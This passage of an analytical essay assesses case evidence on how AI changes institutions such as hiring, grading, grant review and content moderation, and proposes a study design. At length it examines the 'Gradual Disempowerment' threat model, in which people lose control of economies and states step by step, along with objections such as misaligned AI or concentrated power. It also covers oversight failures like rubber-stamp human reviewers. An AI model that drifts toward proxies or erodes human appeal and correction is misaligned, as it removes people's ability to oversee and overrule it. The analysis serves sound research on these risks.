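However, people do not always follow AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. In Ghana, graders kept to their own views even though GPT-4 ranked applicants better than they did. Keeping a person in charge therefore does not guarantee that bad AI advice will be rejected or good advice followed.

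Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but it may become harder to acquire. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the routine cases that beginners used to learn from. An institution could then keep its experts for difficult decisions but have nobody to replace them in ten years.

### Limits of the comparison

Twelve cases are too few to tell several explanations apart, especially when the cases differ in many ways. They are also not a random sample, because researchers and journalists tend to study institutions where somebody has noticed trouble. This leaves out institutions that adapted quietly and those that are failing without anyone knowing.

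The labels "little", "partly" and "mostly" are rough judgements, because there is no common measure of reliance on proxies. For example, if busy employers on Freelancer.com were following a simple rule, they would belong under "partly", which would weaken an important piece of evidence against the claim. The ALEKS comparison does not have this problem, because its two groups took the same kind of test, but it covers only mathematics.

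AI has also changed faster than researchers can publish. The reports curl received went from mostly worthless to often useful in about a year. The main data on Freelancer.com end in July 2024, and many experiments used models that are now well out of date. Some outcomes will take much longer to appear, such as whether the research funded in 2025 was worth the money.

### A study that could settle the question

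A better test would compare many institutions of one kind that differ in how much they rely on proxies and in how much unsupervised work they use. Scholarship and graduate training programmes would be suitable because they choose people every year and later see how well those people do. Researchers might recruit 300 programmes that have kept records since 2018 and accepted at least 100 people before ChatGPT's release and at least 100 after it.

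Researchers should measure reliance on proxies from decisions made in 2021, before AI could affect them. One way is to check how often a formula using only the recorded scores reaches the same decision as the programme. If it matches 95% of the decisions, staff rarely departed from the scores, whereas if it matches 65%, they often used their own judgement.

Exposure to AI should be measured from documents of the same period, as in Chirikov's study of syllabi. It would be the share of each programme's selection score that came from unsupervised work AI can now do well. A programme that based 60% of the score on a take-home essay and the rest on an interview would have an exposure of 0.6.

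To measure the outcome, each programme could test its participants under supervision after a year, provided it had given a similar test before ChatGPT. Accuracy would be the correlation between participants' original ranking and their results. The researchers would then estimate

change in accuracy = a + β × P + γ × U + δ × P × U + θ × V

where P is reliance on proxies, U is exposure through unsupervised work and V is the growth in applications per hour of assessors' time. P and U are measured from their averages, and a is the change in a programme that is average on both and has no growth in applications. If proxies are the problem, β should be clearly negative. If unsupervised work is the problem, γ should be. A negative δ would mean that unsupervised work does more harm where institutions also rely on proxies, which would support a more modest version of the claim. A negative θ would point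 to volume.

By a rough calculation, 300 programmes would be enough to detect a change of about 0.03 in the correlation for each standard deviation of P or U. Programmes see results only for the people they accept, so the researchers would have to correct for this or ask programmes to accept a few applicants by lottery.

Institutions that rely on proxies may still differ from others in other ways, such as being larger or less trusted. To control for these differences, some programmes could ask all new applicants for both a supervised and an unsupervised piece of work, then randomly choose which one counts and whether a fixed formula or an assessor's own judgement decides the outcome. The random choice would serve the same purpose as the randomly selected questions that Rismanchian and colleagues used in ALEKS.

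To test the inside route, researchers could give assessors old applications with known outcomes and show half the assessors an AI's recommendations, including some wrong ones. No real applicant would suffer from the mistakes. Applicants chosen in 2027 would not have a year of results until 2028, when people will be using different models, so the experiment would need repeating with each new group.

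## What the evidence means for gradual disempowerment

An experiment with scholarship programmes could show which institutions make worse decisions once AI arrives, but not whether people are losing control of the institutions they depend on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose this control permanently, even if no AI system tries to take it.

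### How people could lose influence step by step

The argument starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. A company needs workers, and the wages it pays let them buy what they want. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In the United States, pay for work equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

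AI could replace much of this participation. A company that has people approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI act alone. Even the prospect of automation could speed this up, because it gives firms and students less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them. The paper compares this with states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. AI could also make existing bad incentives more harmful by acting on them more effectively. For example, a media company that profits from addictive videos could use AI to work out what keeps each viewer watching.

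The same connections that might let governments restrain companies, and voters restrain governments, can also spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid an income to everyone who had lost their job, those people would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

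Disempowerment becomes irreversible when people no longer have the money, knowledge or political power to undo it. They might still live comfortably but have little say over the future. In the worst case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

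"Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly theoretical. It focuses on the economy, culture and the state, but suggests that similar arguments apply to law and research. Cases from hiring, education, grant review and content moderation can test some of the early steps it describes on a small scale.

### Where proxies come in

*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems drifting away from human interests by "advancing proxies of success" that differ from what is good for people. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

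Suppose a housing office receives 1,000 applications a week and publishes the share it decides within ten days. Its caseworkers decide 85% of applications in that time. They also depart from the standard rules in 50 unusual cases a week, such as a family fleeing violence who cannot provide documents. The office then gives the work to an AI system that decides every application within a day but gets those 50 cases wrong. The published figure rises to 100%, although 5% of applicants now get a wrong decision that a caseworker would have avoided.

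The office can also manage with far fewer caseworkers, who were the most likely to notice the mistakes. A proxy can make people easier to replace and then hide what was lost when they left. This is why proxies may matter more to gradual disempowerment than to the problems with cover letters and essays, where unsupervised work explained more.

The danger comes from using a number as the only evidence of success. The office might have made the same mistake without publishing a figure, and a better figure might have revealed it. If the office also had independent caseworkers decide a random sample of applications again, it would soon find families it had wrongly rejected.

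### Losing a measure and losing influence

A measure can fail without people losing influence. When tailored letters stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com, employers knew less about applicants, but they still decided whom to hire. They could ignore the letters, ask for a sample of work or hire nobody.

People can also lose influence while decisions improve. An AI system might award disability benefits more accurately than officials did, but leave nobody able to appeal or question the criteria. At first, more people would get the right amount. If the government later set the system to reject half of all claims, no official could refuse the order, and applicants would have no official to persuade.

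The teaching charity in Ghana delegated a task without giving up control of it, which shows why it helps to distinguish the two. Human graders had no say over the invitations that GPT-4 decided, but the charity could have gone back to using human graders the following year.

Most research on AI and institutions measures accuracy, such as whether grades still match test scores. Far fewer studies examine who can change a decision or the rule behind it. Appeals are the closest measure of this. At Meta, users needed journalists to intervene, which suggests that the ordinary appeals process gave them little influence.

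### Losses that nobody has to repair

The cases support the argument most where the people harmed cannot force others to fix the problem. On Freelancer.com, for example, the loss falls mainly on able workers. Employers have the power to change the market but little reason to do so, because it can keep working well enough for them.

Meta is in a similar position with the users it wrongly bans. It needs billions of users, but not any particular one. A shop owner who loses her account may lose most of her customers, while Meta loses a tiny fraction of its advertising income. Users could threaten to leave together, but each would have to give up friends or customers who stayed.

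Neither case depended on AI making people unnecessary. Large organisations have always been able to ignore individuals. AI makes this easier when it replaces staff who might have taken an individual's side, like the Meta employees who helped a threatened journalist.

Hiring provides another kind of support, because applicants and employers now both use AI. A chatbot can write an applicant's letter, a second model can score it, and a third can conduct the interview. Kulveit and colleagues expect that texts and ideas that suit AI systems will spread more easily, and that human creators will cater to AI much as they now cater to recommendation algorithms. Screening models that rate their own summaries more highly would encourage this.

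So far, though, people have usually kept the final decision, as recruiters did in the Philippine experiment. We therefore can't judge from the growth of AI in hiring alone how much control people have lost.

### Repairs that brought people back

Some institutions responded to AI by involving more people. Princeton brought back proctors, and employers can still fall back on in-person interviews. Wikipedia's editors restricted AI-written text through their own discussions. The ERC dropped most of its plan for longer waits between applications after researchers objected. These cases are evidence against the idea that institutions will always remove people once AI offers a cheaper alternative.

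Repairs such as proctored exams are weaker evidence about the long run. A university pays for proctors because it wants to know what a student has learnt, and employers care about the result because they may want to hire that student. If AI did nearly all the work that graduates now do, employers would have much less reason to care. The argument for gradual disempowerment is about that later stage, so repairs made while human skill is still valuable cannot refute it.

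The success of cheaper freelancers in the jobs most exposed to AI may be an early sign of this change. Some tests of human ability could disappear even though they still work, because nobody needs the results.

Universities would still have some reasons to keep exams. Many students want to know whether they understand a subject, and the public may want doctors who can work without AI. But with little support from employers, these reasons would have to be strong enough to justify the cost of exams.

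Adding people does not always give anyone more influence, either. Proctors protect honest students from classmates who cheat, but they cannot change an exam or how it is marked. The faculty's vote to bring proctors back is better evidence of human control than the number of proctors.

### Would people lose power to AI or to other people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay presented as rough notes, gives the most detailed objections. It accepts that most people could lose power, but argues that the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what people want it to) or leave a small group of humans in charge.

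Its economic objection is that if people no longer earn wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest on their behalf. Wealth would probably become extremely unequal, but some people would still have plenty of it. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earn.

The essay makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most films, songs and news, but people with money will choose what to consume. Those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. As for the state, the essay argues that presidents and heads of AI companies are unlikely to let themselves lose control, because they are few enough to coordinate and well-aligned AI could warn them. Its guess is that if people solve alignment, all of humanity losing power is about ten times less likely than either an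 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument, some of whom co-wrote the paper, reply that these protections are weaker than they look. Property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People whose work has no value could not recover from losing their savings by going back to work, as people can today. Consumers also get many of their preferences from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what they want to buy.

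The defenders also question whether leaders would stay in control. A government's AI might serve the government as an organisation rather than the people who formally lead it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, for example, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But kings did not lose their power quietly, which weakens the comparison. Parliament secured its position only after one king was executed and another was deposed.

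They disagree about coordination too. According to the essay, wise AI advisers will help leaders avoid a disaster that none of them wants. But each country in an arms race could have an excellent AI diplomat and still not trust the others to disarm.

The cases fit the essay's prediction of concentrated power better than they fit a loss of power by all humans. When people lost influence, it went to whoever ran or supplied the AI, such as Meta or the maker of a screening model. No case shows an AI system gaining power for aims of its own.

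This makes little difference to a banned user, but it matters for the remedy. A court can give orders to a company with known owners and executives, as Brazil's electoral court did when it told Meta to treat candidates equally. Such orders would be much harder to enforce if nobody inside the company understood the system well enough to carry them out. Meta's changing explanations for the No Kings suspension suggest that a company can formally control a system without understanding it. But Meta restored the account quickly, so somebody could still overrule the system.

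### Can people fix the problems as they appear?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that slow problems leave time to respond. People will understand the risks better once they begin to see them, and they will have more capable AI to help. Work on sudden dangers, such as a coup carried out with AI, might then deserve priority.

The cases partly support this view, since Princeton's faculty and employers on Freelancer.com both adapted. But time helps only those who can change the rules, and able freelancers cannot.

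Delay can also make a repair harder. Suppose an institution has 200 experienced assessors and stops training new ones because AI handles the simple cases. If 10% of the remaining assessors leave each year, it will have about 70 after ten years without dismissing anyone. It could still cancel its AI contract in a day, but it would need years to train enough people to take over.

### Were institutions healthy before AI?

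The argument assumes that institutions serve people fairly well to begin with. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two law professors at Boston University, makes a similar assumption but predicts faster and more certain damage, calling current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions. It defines institutions as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or journalism, which guide organisations such as hospitals and newspapers.

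In their view, AI does this even when it works as designed. It weakens expertise because people who hand a task to a machine stop practising it and no longer pass on what they know. It cuts short the discussion in which staff question a rule or decide that a case is an exception. It also isolates people by replacing conversations with colleagues, so they get less practice at handling disagreement.

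Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a computer warning that the United States had launched missiles. He judged it to be a false alarm and disobeyed orders by not reporting it. They argue that an institution without people like Petrov would lose a source of moral courage. This fits the worry that an AI moderator would carry out a biased instruction that a human might refuse or reveal.

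Their wider claim is too strong for the evidence. They say AI can only look backwards because it depends on existing data, yet AI tools have found dozens of security flaws in curl that its maintainers had missed. The maintainers kept their expertise because they had to judge every report. Awuah and colleagues also found that AI was better than experienced graders at choosing teachers. AI can weaken an institution, but these cases give no reason to think it always will.

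Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work rather than as they do, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman disclosed that the AI model Claude helped draft his response.

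The reviewer, Paul Horwitz, thinks this is incomplete because institutions also depend on shared habits and loyalties that a list of costs and benefits can leave out. But he agrees that the decline began earlier, and describes AI as an accelerant poured over a house already on fire.

If institutions were already weak, they have less to lose from AI. For example, replacing the evaluators who were poor at picking out experts from written pitches would have done little harm. But a weak institution may also be less able to notice a problem or agree on how to fix it. A newspaper that has already dismissed its fact-checkers will lose fewer of them to AI, but it will also be worse at spotting an invented quotation.

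An institution's condition before AI therefore matters when judging later changes. If a platform rejected half of all valid appeals in 2021 and still does, AI has not caused the failure, though it may have made the failure cheaper to continue. If we compared the platform with an ideal appeals process instead, we would wrongly blame AI for the whole failure.

### Survival in an altered form

In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, Munger is more confident that universities will last. Oxford has survived for centuries by reinventing itself, and it has no single centre whose loss would bring it down. Universities also have time to adapt because they are not judged by quarterly profits. They have kept some surveys and economic records going for decades, which few companies would have reason to do.

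Munger worries more about what universities will reward. Academics already gain more from writing papers than from reading them. If AI lets each of them write 100 times as many, they could all end up no further ahead of their rivals, with more papers than anyone has time to read. He would rather they used the time AI saves to read, check other people's analyses and talk to the public.

An institution's survival alone would therefore be poor evidence against gradual disempowerment. A university that had failed to adapt could still have students, buildings and record numbers of publications. To tell the difference, we would have to check whether its students learn and whether anybody uses its research. Munger's hopes depend largely on academics keeping the freedom to decide what they value, which is itself a form of human influence.

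In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another reason for confidence. They compare AI with electricity, which changed society enormously but took decades to spread because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect people to keep control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

Princeton's slow response fits this picture of organisations that take years to change. Meta fits it less well, because its written rules helped it hand much of its reviewers' work to LLMs within months. Slow change would not rule out disempowerment, since the argument is about a gradual loss. The speed of change matters less than whether the people supervising AI can still overrule it.

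### What the argument still needs

Trouble like that in the cases would not become a lasting loss of human influence unless, among other things, people lost their say in many important institutions, including courts and governments. A freelancer who cannot prove her ability has a serious problem, but she can still vote and look for other work.

For gradual disempowerment to occur, institutions that ignore people would also have to survive at least as easily as those that listen, and nobody has shown that they do. Meta may save billions of dollars by automating moderation, but that is not yet evidence that platforms with human moderators will disappear. Researchers could compare similar organisations over several years to see whether those with more human review lose customers or funding.

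Losses in one part of society would then have to make repairs harder in another. The cases contain little evidence of this because most concern a single institution. The dispute in Brazil comes closest, since Meta's moderation system could have affected the election of a government that regulates the company. But a court intervened, so the case also shows one institution restraining another. The case would be stronger evidence for the argument if the court had lacked the knowledge to check whether Meta had obeyed, or if politicians had feared losing their audience by supporting the court.

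Finally, people would have to be unable to reverse the change even when most wanted to. Princeton, the NIH and the ERC all changed their rules within a few years after a problem became clear, though not always because of AI. A better test would be an institution that tried to restore human judgement and failed, perhaps because it had lost its experts or could not operate without its supplier.

### Signs of drift

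Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across whole societies, using measures such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would help, but they could take years to collect, and a rise in AI use would not by itself mean that people had lost control. Changes inside individual institutions could provide earlier warnings.

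| What to look at | Sign of drift | Reassuring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | A reform removes them, or AI decides them too | A person with the power to reverse a decision hears them |
| Corrections | People need a journalist or an inside contact | Ordinary complaints succeed about as often |
| Published results | They improve while independent checks find more mistakes | Both improve together |
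| Rules | Only the AI's supplier can explain or change how it scores | The institution can do both, and outsiders can object |
| Staff | Nobody could do the work if the AI stopped | People regularly decide some cases without it |
| Training | Beginners no longer handle any cases | Beginners learn on cases that an expert checks |

How an institution repairs its selection process is especially informative about gradual disempowerment. An employer flooded with applications could interview the best candidates, or it could let a model reject people without giving a reason. Both would reduce the workload, but only the interview gives applicants a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Similarly, a funder could limit applications to give its reviewers more time, or it could replace the reviewers with a model's score.

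However, less human review is not always a sign of drift. A foundation that draws lots between equally good proposals uses less judgement, but it does not hand control to the owner of an AI system. Its staff can explain the draw to applicants and end it the following year.

Independent checks need not be expensive. If a platform gave outside reviewers a random sample of 400 decisions and they found mistakes in 5%, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%. The reviewers would have to see the original posts and judge whether each one did harm, because relying on the platform's labels could repeat its mistakes. Repeating the check each year would show whether the error rate changed a lot after a staff cut.

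These signs are proxies too, and Goodhart's law applies to them. A rule that a person must approve every decision would look like strong protection even if the reviewer approved 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, with less than 30 seconds for each. An inspector could test the review by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects.
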